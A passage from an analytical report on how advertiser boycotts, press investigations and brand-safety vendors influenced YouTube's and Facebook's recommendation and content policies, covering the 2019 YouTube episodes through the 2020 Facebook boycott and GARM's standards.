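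YouTube told Bergen and colleagues that advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos in the previous 60 days, and that it would refund them. At its average rate for 2019, YouTube sold about $2.5 billion of ads every 60 days. The refunds therefore came to roughly $3 of every $1 million in ad sales, and moving ads off these videos would cost the company almost nothing.

Watson had also shown that the recommendation system played a part. When he clicked on a video of an adult woman, YouTube suggested videos of young girls, and once he watched one of those, it suggested more. Euronews (2019) reported that journalists at TechCrunch had reproduced these suggestions. But the advertisers' public statements were about content and brands. Epic Games asked what YouTube would do "to eliminate this type of content from their service". AT&T said it would stay away until YouTube could protect its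 brand from "offensive content of any kind", as quoted in Fox 29's *Nestle, AT&T pull YouTube ads over pedophile concerns* (2019).

Within days, YouTube had deleted accounts and channels and reported illegal activity to the authorities. It then said it would demonetize videos of minors that attracted inappropriate comments, even if the videos themselves were harmless. On February 28, eleven days after Watson's video, it announced that it had switched off comments on tens of millions of videos and would do the same on more videos of minors over the next few months. Only a small number of creators could keep their comments, and they had to moderate them actively, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Disables Comments On Tens Of Millions Of Videos Featuring Kids* (2019).

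The broad shutdown of comments changed the content rules and went well beyond what YouTube had promised in 2017. It also removed what YouTube called "a core part of the YouTube experience", which creators used to build an audience. The advertisers' withdrawal probably contributed, because the shutdown came about a week after they left, whereas press reports alone had led only to a narrower measure in 2017. Watson's video and the news coverage also put pressure on YouTube, though, so the advertisers' influence is hard to separate. The measures YouTube announced that month dealt with comments, accounts and ads, but the recommendation system kept grouping the videos together.

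### The New York Times investigation

Jonas Kaiser and Yasodora Córdova, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Adrian Rauchfleisch, of National Taiwan University, had meanwhile come across the same problem by accident while mapping political channels in Brazil. *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) describes how they started with 1,851 channels, collected the channels YouTube recommended alongside each one, and repeated this for the newly found channels, five steps in all. The resulting network had 12,341 channels, including a cluster of sexually suggestive ones. When they collected the top 20 recommendations for the most popular videos in that cluster, they found a group of channels that mostly showed small children, often lightly dressed.

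This could happen without anyone at YouTube intending it. A recommendation system learns which videos the same people tend to watch. If some viewers seek out videos of partly clothed children, the system offers more of them, both to those viewers and to others with similar histories. The harm came from grouping these videos and directing viewers to them. Each video was harmless on its own, so a filter that judged each one by its content would have passed most of them.

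On June 3, 2019, the New York Times reported that a Brazilian mother had noticed that a video of her 10-year-old daughter playing in a backyard pool had reached 400,000 views within days. Tubefilter checked YouTube's recommendations the same day and reported in *YouTube's "Wormhole" Of Videos And Comments Fetishizing Young Children Is Still Thriving* (2019) that they still led to similar videos, many with predatory comments, more than three months after YouTube had begun its crackdown.

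It is less clear how easily an ordinary viewer would end up there. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch found that more than half of the channels in their network eventually led to the problematic ones, but most were more than ten clicks away from them. Watson needed far fewer clicks, but he started from a video much closer to the cluster.

The Times reported that researchers said turning off recommendations on videos of children would prevent a repeat. YouTube declined. It told the newspaper that recommendations drove 70% of its views, as Tubefilter reported, and that turning them off would hurt creators, according to The Week's *YouTube's algorithm reportedly led users from sexual content to videos*. It would instead limit recommendations for some of the videos. Its product director for trust and safety also disputed the diagnosis, saying it was "not clear" that the recommendation engine took people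 in one direction or another.

The harm to creators was a serious reason. Most family channels had done nothing wrong, and without recommendations many would have lost most of their audience. But YouTube had accepted harm to the same creators in February, when it took away their comments, probably because comments are worth much less to it than recommendations. Senator Josh Hawley concluded more bluntly that YouTube was protecting its ad revenue. The 70% is an average for the whole site, and YouTube did not publish a figure for children's videos, so outsiders could not work out how much it would have lost, though it was surely more than $8,000.

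YouTube announced in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* that it was reducing recommendations of "minors in risky situations" and had already done so for tens of millions of videos. It did not explain how it decided that a situation was risky. Three days later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to ask whether YouTube would turn off recommendations for videos of minors until it could show they were safe, and whether it would accept an independent audit. Blumenthal pressed a Google executive on the matter at a hearing on June 25 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-572*). She replied that YouTube now treated child exploitation content as "borderline" and recommended it less. Blackburn called this inadequate.

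Hawley had by then announced a bill to force video sites to turn off recommendations for videos of children. The bill would have fined companies up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Bill Targets YouTube's Kids Content Amid Probe Report*, but it never became law.

### When the objective changed

YouTube has changed its optimization objective more than once, but the boycotts do not explain the timing well. It switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, five years before the first large withdrawal. It later added measures of viewer satisfaction, including likes, dislikes and surveys. In a January 2019 post, YouTube described this addition as a response to people's frustration with clickbait and dated it only to "a few years ago", which suggests the middle of the decade. The post does not mention advertisers, and YouTube had reason to make both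 changes without pressure from them, because viewers who feel cheated may leave.

YouTube continued to pursue viewers' attention after it added the satisfaction measures. According to Scientific American, Google's AI division, Google Brain, took over YouTube's recommendations in 2015, and admiring articles then described how much it had increased engagement.

In the same January 2019 post, YouTube said it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, and of harmful misinformation, such as fake cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of 9/11. The videos would stay online, and people could still find them through search or a subscription. Human evaluators rated videos using public guidelines, and their ratings helped train the machine learning systems that made the recommendations.

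| Date | Pressure beforehand | YouTube's response | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Misleading thumbnails | Optimizes watch time instead of clicks | Objective |
| Mid-2010s | Viewers' complaints about clickbait | Adds surveys, likes and dislikes | Objective |
| November 22, 2017 | Press reports of predatory comments | Promises to turn off comments where it detects predators | Content rule |
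| January 25, 2019 | Press reports about conspiracy videos | Demotes borderline content | Demotion |
| February 2019 | Watson's video and advertisers' withdrawal | Turns off comments on tens of millions of videos and demonetizes some | Content rule and placement |
| June 3, 2019 | New York Times inquiry | Announces demotion of some videos of minors | Demotion |

Demoting borderline content was the closest YouTube came in these years to changing its recommendation system's objective. The company estimated that the demotion applied to less than 1% of the videos on the site, so it was more a patch than a new objective. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that welcomed the change, called it a "counterweight" to engagement-driven models.

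YouTube announced the demotion 23 days before Watson posted his video, so the advertisers' withdrawal in February 2019 could not have prompted it. The pressure visible in January came from journalists and a former employee. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, had been publishing analyses of what the system promoted since the 2016 American election, and The Markup traces years of press criticism to those analyses. BuzzFeed published an investigation of the "Up Next" recommendations on January 24, 2019, and YouTube announced the demotion the next day (Kelleher 2019, *Up Next*). YouTube could not have designed such a change in a day, so it was presumably already working on it, and the article can at most have affected when YouTube announced it.

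The 2017 boycotts may still have contributed indirectly. After the first one, YouTube built software to sort videos for advertisers, and this may have helped it demote videos later, since demotion also requires sorting them. Executives may have worried that conspiracy videos would provoke another withdrawal. There is little evidence for either possibility.

Credit for the demotion of children's videos in June is harder to assign. Tubefilter reported that YouTube had agreed to limit recommendations as a result of the Times's inquiries. Max Fisher, one of the reporters, wrote that the system stopped linking the videos together immediately after the newspaper contacted the company. Mediaite's *NY Times Report Finds Youtube's Algorithm May Have Driven Users to Videos* reports that YouTube first told him the timing was a coincidence and then that it "might have been related". If YouTube had been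 working on the change since February, the advertisers could claim some credit, since their withdrawal had at least made the problem cost YouTube money. But Watson had demonstrated the fault in February, and YouTube did not announce the remedy until June, when the Times was about to publish.

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch doubted that YouTube would have acted without the Times, and noted that the company never contacted them about their research. While the newspaper was asking for comment, YouTube also removed the "related channels" feature they had used to collect their data, saying that few people used it. This made their study impossible to repeat.

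Later episodes follow a similar order. Mozilla Foundation's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* is a timeline of press reports and the fixes YouTube announced after them. In May 2021, for instance, reporters asked why parents could not turn off autoplay in YouTube Kids, and YouTube said it would add the option. Mozilla compiled the list to criticize YouTube, so it cannot be used to estimate how often press reports led to no change.

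### Measuring the demotion

In June, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that views of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. By December the company had made more than 30 changes, and YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported an average drop of 70% in watch time. A footnote explains that YouTube compared four weeks in September and October with January, and counted only viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

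Total viewing of borderline content must have fallen by less than 70%, unless people also stopped finding it in other ways. For example, if half of that viewing had come from such recommendations, a 70% drop in that half would have cut the total by 35%. Outsiders also could not check which videos YouTube counted as borderline.

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), Marc Faddoul, Chaslot and Hany Farid independently estimated how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos. For more than a year they collected the recommendations attached to videos from over a thousand popular news and information channels, and they trained software to recognize conspiracy videos among them. Conspiracy recommendations fell sharply in the months after YouTube announced the change, then partly recovered. By early 2020 they were about 40% less common than at the time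 of the announcement.

The two figures are compatible because the 40% measures recommendations of conspiracy videos and the 70% measures time spent watching a broader category. The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube offered to people with a long history of watching conspiracy videos, who are most at risk. Still, measurements made with two very different methods both show that the demotion had a substantial effect.

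The effect also reached other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) examined how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of videos labeled as conspiracies, which YouTube had been recommending less, trended downward on both sites. But sharing of other videos from conspiracy-oriented channels rose on Reddit. Those channels may have adapted by making videos that the software missed, or their fans may have shared the videos themselves. Buntain and colleagues could not tell which without data from YouTube.

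A later study by researchers at five universities found that YouTube's recommendations did not generally lead people into extremist material, "possibly due to" the 2019 changes, as quoted in Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. The word "possibly" is warranted because the study used data from 2020 and had no earlier period for comparison.

Most of this evidence concerns conspiracy videos and extremism. YouTube published the number of children's videos it demoted, but no comparable measure of how much less people watched them. The character of its other recommendations also did not change. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told the June 2019 hearing that the most common keywords in recommended videos a month earlier had included "hate", "obliterates" and "destroys".

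### Audits since 2025

YouTube's system has changed a lot since 2019, and outsiders still have to infer its objective from its recommendations. Many use *sock puppets*, which are automated accounts or browsers that imitate a user and record the recommendations they get. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported in *New research points to failures by YouTube in protecting children* (Gallagher, 2024) that YouTube recommended misogynistic videos, and videos related to suicide and self-harm, to young users. It recommended a "motivational speech" by Andrew Tate to one account registered to a 13-year-old.

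More recent work suggests that the system responds to more than what people watch. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, deployed 100 sock puppets, each of which watched a sports video, visited news articles on other websites and then returned to YouTube. The text of the recommended videos became more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a scale whose maximum is 1, in a browser that allowed tracking but not in one that blocked it. The shift is tiny and the results are preliminary. The method can't distinguish a video that repeats a false claim from one that debunks it, since both would resemble the claim.

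In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) followed chains of recommendations on YouTube Shorts, the platform's feed of brief vertical videos, and compared still images and captions from each video. Topics drifted consistently along the chains, and chains that began with politically sensitive subjects behaved differently from the others. This is evidence that the system steers people, though the drift may be harmless or even welcome.

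European law now requires large platforms to pay for independent audits, which give auditors access that academics lack. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the results. The accounting firm EY, which audited YouTube, changed the user's settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the settings influenced the system. This test is useful for checking whether the controls work, but a system optimizing almost any objective could pass it. The study also criticizes the audits for overlooking how people experience the controls.

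The audit closest to the events of 2019 concerns channels that star children. In *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) used AI models to score videos for signs of exploitation, such as scripted performances, exaggerated distress in titles and thumbnails, and the exposure of private moments. They compared videos from the same channel so that differences in audience size between channels would not distort the result. Videos with emotional bait had 65.6% more views than the channel's other videos, those with scripted performances 56% more, and those that violated a child's privacy 40.3% more. Product placement made no significant difference.

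These figures measure what gets views, and Wei and colleagues could not tell whether the recommendation system or the viewers' own taste was responsible. Their software also flagged too much, since people who checked a sample disagreed with its label on about a third of the videos it had marked as exploitative overall. But if the pattern is real, parents who film their children have a financial reason to make them cry on camera, and advertisers have less reason to object than they did in 2019, because a family video with a tearful thumbnail looks like a safe place for an ad.

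## The 2020 boycott of Facebook

Advertisers left YouTube after finding their own ads beside awful content. Campaigners, by contrast, started the July 2020 boycott of Facebook, and they wrote their demands before the month began. They could therefore have asked Facebook to change how it ranked posts, even if no advertiser would have thought of it.

Six organizations launched the campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, on June 17, about three weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. According to Common Sense Media's *ADL, NAACP, Sleeping Giants, Common Sense, Free Press, and Color of Change* (2020), they asked large companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July. Most were civil rights or media groups, but Sleeping Giants was an activist network that had already persuaded many brands to stop advertising on the far-right site Breitbart. One of their grievances was that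 Facebook had treated President Trump's inflammatory posts more leniently than other platforms had.

### What the campaign asked for

Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* lists ten demands. The campaign wanted a top executive with civil rights expertise, regular independent audits, and refunds for advertisers whose ads ran next to posts Facebook later removed. It wanted Facebook to take down groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, vaccine misinformation or climate denial, and to stop exempting politicians from its rules. It also wanted people facing severe harassment to be able to reach a live employee.

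Only the sixth of the ten demands directly concerned what Facebook's systems promoted. It asked the company to stop recommending or amplifying groups associated with hate, misinformation or conspiracies, and posts from those groups. Meeting it would have demoted one category of material, so Facebook could have met all ten demands without changing its optimization objective, unless the new executive had insisted on a change.

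This is odd, because the campaign's supporters did blame the ranking. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2020) accused Facebook of burying an internal report that warned about its engagement algorithms, and the organizers complained in their closing statement that the algorithms "push hate, violent conspiracy theories, and disinformation". The organizers probably found it easier to rally companies behind removing hate groups than behind changing a formula whose weights nobody outside Facebook knew.

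### How much money left

More than 1,000 advertisers publicly joined the boycott, among them Coca-Cola, Starbucks and Verizon, but Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers. *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020) cites estimates from the analytics firm Pathmatics for the 100 companies that had spent the most in the first half of the year. They spent $221.4 million from July 1 to July 29, 12% less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. Only nine of them had announced a pullback, and those nine cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $500,000. If these figures compare the same periods, the nine companies account for most of the $30 million drop, and the other 91 spent only about 2% less.

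The top 100 advertisers' share of Facebook's revenue fell from just under a fifth in 2019 to about 16% by the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020). At that share, a 12% cut in their spending would reduce Facebook's revenue by 1.9%. The real shortfall was probably larger, because these companies would normally have spent more than in 2019. If their spending would otherwise have grown by 10%, it was 20% lower than it would have been, and Facebook lost about 3% of its July revenue, or 1% of the quarter's. Hill reports a higher figure for the money at stake, $7 billion from 200 major corporations. If that was a year's spending and all of it stopped for a month, Facebook would still have lost less than 3% of the quarter's revenue.

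Facebook's ad revenue grew by 10% in the first three weeks of July, about as fast as in the previous quarter. In October, Facebook (2020) reported that total third-quarter revenue had risen 22% to $21.5 billion, so growth over the remaining ten weeks must have been roughly 26%. The company attributed the growth to the pandemic, which had moved shopping online. Growth had been seven percentage points higher in the same quarter of 2019 (Fortune, 2020), but a boycott worth about 1% of revenue can explain only a little of that slowdown.

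Most companies had committed to pausing their ads for one month. Unilever suspended its ads for the rest of the year, for its own reasons. Procter & Gamble, which had kept its ads off YouTube for 13 months, did not join the campaign.

### Why an auction blunts a boycott

Facebook auctions each opportunity to show someone an ad. In a simplified auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a soft-drink company bids $12 for a thousand views, a mattress shop bids $11 and a maker of phone games bids $10. The soft-drink company wins and pays $11. If it joins a boycott, the mattress shop wins and pays $10, so Facebook loses $1 rather than $11. If the third bid were $3, Facebook would lose $8. Facebook has millions of advertisers, so the next bid is usually only slightly lower.

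When the pandemic pushed auction prices down in the spring of 2020, a few months before the boycott, game companies with standing low bids bought up the ad space, Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, told analysts in the company's *Second Quarter 2020 Follow Up Call* (2020). He also said that the vast majority of the business was now "direct response", meaning ads that try to get an immediate purchase or download. Only a minority of Facebook's top 100 advertisers would have appeared on the trade magazine Ad Age's list of leading advertisers. A firm that sells phone games through direct-response ads has little brand to protect, and many small businesses had few other places to advertise.

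In an auction, companies that ignore the boycott also get to buy ads at lower prices. Whether they gain depends on whether their ads still work.

### One brand that stayed

Devaux (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, studied the boycott using the records of an American skincare brand that did not cut its spending on Facebook and Instagram ads during it. The brand also bought ads from Microsoft, which ran on Bing and other sites. Any change in how people responded to the brand's ads because of the pandemic or the season should have affected both sets of ads similarly, so Devaux compared the change in the Facebook and Instagram ads with the change in the Microsoft ads. The comparison used weekly data from June 2019 to December 2020 and treated the boycott as lasting from mid-June to the end of August 2020.

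Relative to the Microsoft ads, the *click-through rate* (the share of views that lead to a click) fell by 18.8% and the price per thousand views fell by 48.6%. Both rose again after August 19, when Facebook acted against thousands of groups, pages and accounts that it linked to hate or conspiracy theories. Neither changed measurably after September 17, when Facebook tightened its rules for groups. Devaux got the same results using Google search ads as the comparison, and found a sharper drop in the brand's US ads than in its Italian ads.

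Devaux gives two explanations for the drop in click-through rate. Ads may do worse next to unpleasant content, and those inside the news feed did lose more clicks than those elsewhere on the site. The sudden departure of so many advertisers may also have disrupted the software that decides who sees which ad. Men's share of the brand's ad views rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, although the brand was trying to reach women. That shift can explain only part of the drop, because even if none of the men had clicked, their extra 7% of the views would have lowered the click-through rate by only about 7%.

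The reported numbers are not quite consistent. The cost of a click is the price of a view divided by the click-through rate, so if the price of a view fell 49% and the click-through rate fell 19%, the cost of a click should have fallen about 37%. Devaux estimates that it rose about 80%. The mismatch may arise because Devaux added a small constant to the click-through rates to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and excluded six observations without clicks from the cost estimate. The results are more reliable as evidence that view prices and click-through rates fell than as measures of how much they fell.

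A single brand's experience is also weak evidence of Facebook's prices in general. If the price of a view had halved for everyone, Facebook would have needed to show more than twice as many ads to increase its revenue by 10% in July. The skincare brand was probably unusual, perhaps because it normally bid against the consumer brands that had left. Devaux acknowledges that the results might have been different in another industry.

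The cause of the recovery is also unclear. Many of the boycotters were due back in August, and their bids would have raised prices even if nobody had noticed the bans. Devaux found that the brand's ads still did badly in the first two weeks of August and recovered only afterward. This timing fits the bans better than a mass return on August 1, but companies may have taken a few weeks to restart their campaigns. By mid-September there was little left to recover, so the new group rules had less chance to show an effect.

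Devaux suggests that the bans helped because the press covered them heavily, while the September rules got little attention. If so, a platform gains more from well-publicized bans than from improvements to its systems that few people notice, such as a new weight in a ranking formula.

### What Facebook conceded

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told employees in late June that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". Hill also quotes him as saying that Facebook would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue". In the transcript that The Information obtained, he added "or to any percent of our revenue" and called the boycott more of a reputational issue than an economic one. Fortune reported that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said a month later that Facebook was working on hate speech, but "not because of pressure from advertisers".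 These denials are weak evidence that the boycott had no effect, because Facebook would have invited another by admitting that this one worked.

Facebook did make changes. Zuckerberg announced the first ones on June 26, the same day as the remarks to employees. The coalition replied, in a statement published by the NAACP, that these changes would not "make a dent in the problem". The table lists the main changes over the following nine months.

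| Date | What Facebook did | Result | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | Labeled some contentious posts, widened its ban on support for white nationalism and banned calls to harass people | Content-rule change | Protests after Floyd's murder |
| July 2020 | Published a civil rights audit and announced a senior civil rights post | Promise | Audit under way since 2018 |
| July 2020 | Cited its work with the ad industry on brand safety and agreed to an industry audit | Promise about placement | Work under way since 2019 |
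| August 2020 | Promised an outside audit of its enforcement figures | Promise | Criticism of its self-reporting |
| August 2020 | Removed groups linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory and to militias, and stopped recommending others | Content-rule change and demotion | Violence at protests, approaching election |
| September 2020 | Stopped recommending health groups | Demotion | Pandemic misinformation |
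| October 2020 | Banned Holocaust denial | Content-rule change | A decade of lobbying |
| March 2021 | Stopped recommending political groups and showed posts from rule-breaking groups lower in the feed | Demotion | Attack on the US Capitol |

None of these announcements changed the overall objective. The organizers overstated the campaign's effect when they claimed in a statement at the end of July that without it and its supporters, "none of this would have happened" (Stop Hate for Profit). The auditors had published their first report in December 2018, according to Relman Colfax's *Civil Rights Audit Final Report*, and Sandberg wrote in Facebook's *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) that they had done most of the work long before the boycott. Facebook also removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the second quarter, more than twice as many as in the first (Axios, *Facebook steps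 up hate speech crackdown, removing 22.5 million posts in Q2*, 2020), but the quarter ended on June 30, only two weeks after the campaign began. The boycott is more likely to have prompted the promised audit of enforcement figures, which closely matched one of the demands. Daily Maverick (2020) reported that promise in August, and Facebook hired the accounting firm EY for the audit the following May.

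The audit came closer to addressing the ranking problem than most of the campaign's demands did. Fortune reported that the auditors had warned that Facebook's algorithms might fuel extreme and polarizing content. Facebook set up a team to study racial bias in its algorithms, which is a different problem from promoting extreme content.

Facebook offered advertisers its membership in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an industry body in which large advertisers and platforms agreed on categories of unsuitable content. Hill found that a Facebook marketing executive cited GARM in messages to advertisers, and that the company cited it again on July 30 in its point-by-point reply to the campaign. Membership showed that Facebook accepted the advertisers' standards but did not commit it to the campaigners' demands. GARM's governing documents did not include the campaign's opposition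 to racism. Wehner told analysts that Facebook's work with GARM addressed some of what advertisers that had paused their spending had asked for. Brands worried about their ads appearing beside unsuitable content could accept that and return, even though people facing harassment on Facebook still had no employee to call.

A year later, the organizers were less pleased than they had been in July. Stop Hate for Profit (2021) graded Facebook's response to each group of demands on a four-step scale and gave the company the lowest grade overall, "incremental changes". Two areas earned the second-lowest grade, including groups and recommendations, the area closest to ranking. By then Facebook had stopped recommending groups tied to violent movements. Alison (2020) had announced this change in *Our Latest Steps to Keep Facebook Groups Safe*, along with a plan to show those groups' posts less often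 in the feed. Facebook (2021) later extended this demotion to groups that broke its other rules.

Yet a few weeks before the November 2020 election, Facebook was also pushing groups in general into people's news feeds, according to the Albany Herald's *Facebook is pushing groups to your News Feed*. The article adds that advocacy organizations were then asking the company to turn off group recommendations until officials had certified the results. A press report quoted on Election Law Blog describes a pro-Trump group that gained more than a million members within two months of its creation that summer. According to an internal presentation in August, Facebook had removed more hate speech from the group than from any other in America. The company took the group down in September.

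The organizers thought some of their biggest wins came from platforms they had not targeted. In June 2020, Reddit published its first site-wide policy on hate and closed a large pro-Trump forum, and YouTube banned six prominent white supremacists. These were all changes to content rules or their enforcement. The companies may have wanted to avoid becoming the next target, although the protests that summer gave them reason to act anyway.

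### How the ranking objective changed

Facebook made its best-known change of objective two and a half years before the boycott. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. No large advertiser boycott had preceded the announcement. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021 suggest Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site.

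The documents also showed how the new objective scored posts. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. A post with two long, furious comments scored the same as one with 60 likes. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic or violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had started posting more negative material because the new system rewarded it.

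Facebook staff proposed remedies before the boycott. In the spring of 2020 the company stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on the chain of reshares it predicted for them. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it noticeably reduced interactions. The platform in the 100-hours worked example faced the same trade-off.

In September 2020, soon after the boycott, Facebook changed its algorithm's objective by cutting the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Angry reactions had once counted for five likes each. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from Haugen's documents, that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before. The campaign probably deserves little credit, because Facebook had already reduced the weight in 2018 and again in April 2020. It also did not announce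 the September cut, which it surely would have done if it had wanted to win back advertisers. The pressure that summer may have helped the employees who wanted the change, but this is a guess.

The worked example assumed that a new ranking would lose 8 of 100 hours of attention, but this change apparently lost none. Some harmful weights may survive for years because nobody with authority tests removing them, and a boycott could succeed without being very large if it made managers run such tests.

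Facebook next reduced political content. In late January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the Capitol, Zuckerberg said on an earnings call that people did not want "politics and fighting to take over their experience", as The Wall Street Journal reported. The company began tests in February. In August, long after most of the boycotters had returned, it said it would put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, which changed the ranking objective for that one subject. Zuckerberg attributed the change to users' wishes, and the attack had also made political content a much bigger liability.

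### The looser rules of 2025

Meta, as the company has called itself since October 2021, reversed much of this on January 7, 2025, less than two weeks before Trump's second inauguration. Zuckerberg announced that it would loosen its content rules by ending its fact-checking program in the United States, allowing more of what it had treated as hate speech on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limiting automated enforcement mainly to severe violations. It would also change its ranking to show more political content again. Advertisers had not asked for any of these changes. Zuckerberg said that the old rules had led to too much censorship and that the recent elections felt like a cultural tipping point toward free speech. Critics saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming president.

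Advertisers did not organize another boycott on the scale of 2020, and Meta's ad revenue grew by 16% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta had assured them that it would keep its brand-safety controls, so companies that disliked the new rules could still keep their ads away from posts that worried them. GARM, where they might have coordinated a response, had shut down in August 2024 after X sued it. Advertisers were also under less pressure to act. Participants in the 2020 boycott told Hill that many companies had joined partly because their own employees wanted them to show where they stood after George Floyd's murder.

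## The brand-safety industry

The controls that Meta kept in 2025 came from the brand-safety industry, which works to keep companies' ads away from content that could damage their reputations. A boycott lasts weeks or months, and platforms can expect most advertisers to return. Verification vendors check ads every day, so an advertiser can move its money whenever a platform's results get worse, which in principle makes the pressure of a boycott permanent.

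Two of the main vendors are the American firms DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). DoubleVerify (2026) reported revenue of $748.3 million for 2025. It measured 9.5 trillion ad transactions that year and charged about 7 cents per thousand.

### One ad, from settings to report

Suppose a cereal company wants to advertise on many news sites. In the buying software, its agency picks the kinds of content to avoid, such as violence or drugs, and how much risk the company will accept for each. The agency also lists sites to exclude and words, perhaps "shooting" and "overdose", that keep the ad off any page containing them. It can pay extra to use a vendor's ratings as well, according to *Third party verification*, Google's guide for users of its ad-buying tool.

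The vendor rates pages by their content. According to *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026), the vendor collects an article's text and details such as the title, then uses AI models and hand-written rules to assign a risk level in each category. When a reader opens the article, the site auctions the ad space. Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification* explains that the buying software uses the page's address to look up its rating. The software does not bid if the rating conflicts with the company's settings. The industry calls this a *pre-bid* check.

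Some pages have no rating because the site hides the page's address from buyers, or because the page hasn't had enough ad traffic for DoubleVerify to classify it. The cereal company can avoid these pages or accept the risk of advertising on them.

If the company wins the auction, the ad arrives with code from the vendor, called a tag. Depending on what the company has bought, the vendor may still block the ad on an unsuitable page or only record where it appeared. The vendor later reports what share of the ads ran on acceptable content.

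Facebook and Instagram feeds have no fixed pages to rate, so DoubleVerify classifies the content directly above and below each ad. A violent video three posts further down does not count against the placement, although the person who saw the ad may see the video seconds later.

Advertisers provide most of DoubleVerify's income. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned $116.5 million from tools for choosing ad space, including pre-bid checks, and $69.6 million from measurement. Only $19.5 million, or 9%, came from the platforms and publishers that sell the space. This should make it fairly independent of the platforms, but it charges by the number of ads it measures, and it can measure ads inside a closed platform only with that platform's cooperation. If clients left a platform because of its reports, it would lose the fees for checking their ads there. The agencies that read the reports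 may also prefer good results, since they chose the placements.

These incentives don't prove that vendors inflate their results, and the nearest evidence is about a platform's own ratings. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Vargo and others that compared Reddit's brand-safety classifications with scores from toxicity-detection software. The study found signs of misclassification, particularly in busy forums, where Reddit had the most ad revenue to lose.

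### What "99% safe" counts

Google advertises YouTube as "99% brand safe" and publishes the calculation. Five days a week, it draws a random sample of 1,000 *impressions* (single showings of an ad). Trained reviewers watch the video that went with each ad and decide whether it was unsafe. The error rate is the share of impressions on unsafe videos, averaged over 60 days and 60,000 impressions. An outside auditor has checked the process for the Media Rating Council, an industry body that accredits measurement.

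According to Google, the error rate has not exceeded 1% on any day in the past year, but the company doesn't publish the rate. It gives a margin of error of 5% to 10% of the measured value. In a simple random sample of 60,000, a margin of 10% would require an error rate of at least 0.6%, so the true rate may not be far below 1%. At that rate, a campaign with 100 million impressions could have more than half a million on videos that Google's reviewers would call unsafe.

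The accreditation excludes ads on Shorts, live streams and televisions. Google also cannot review videos deleted or made private before the check, though it considers the effect insignificant.

The calculation also leaves out videos without ads, and this omission matters more for the question of objectives. If YouTube takes the ads off a harmful video, that video drops out of the sample, however often the system recommends it. The platform in the worked example sold 100 hours of attention, 5 of them on harmful content, so its safety rate was 95%. It could raise that rate to 100% by taking the ads off those 5 hours, without changing its ranking, and users would still spend 5 hours on harmful content.

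The score also depends on the standard used. A *safety* rate counts only content that no advertiser should support, while a *suitability* rate reflects each advertiser's stricter preferences. From October 2023 to March 2024, DoubleVerify's dashboard mistakenly showed X's suitability rate instead of its safety rate, according to Fox Business' *X platform's brand safety score for advertisers hurt by error*. Some advertisers saw scores as low as 70% when the safety rate for the same ads was 99.99%, Social Media Today reported. DoubleVerify apologized and said the underlying data had been correct.

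### GARM's categories

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Hill recounts that New Zealand advertisers boycotted the platform and persuaded the World Federation of Advertisers to call on brands everywhere to hold social media companies to account. The federation then launched GARM, which brought large advertisers and their agencies together with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and which produced the industry's best-known shared standard. A representative of the federation told Hill that its members mattered less to Facebook and YouTube than to television channels, so the alliance had limited financial leverage.

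Before GARM, platforms, advertisers and agencies each had their own vocabulary for harmful content, according to GARM (2022). A working group began writing common definitions in November 2019, and GARM published its *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* in September 2020. GARM added misinformation in 2022, bringing the framework to twelve categories, including hate speech, piracy, illegal drugs and "debated sensitive social issue".

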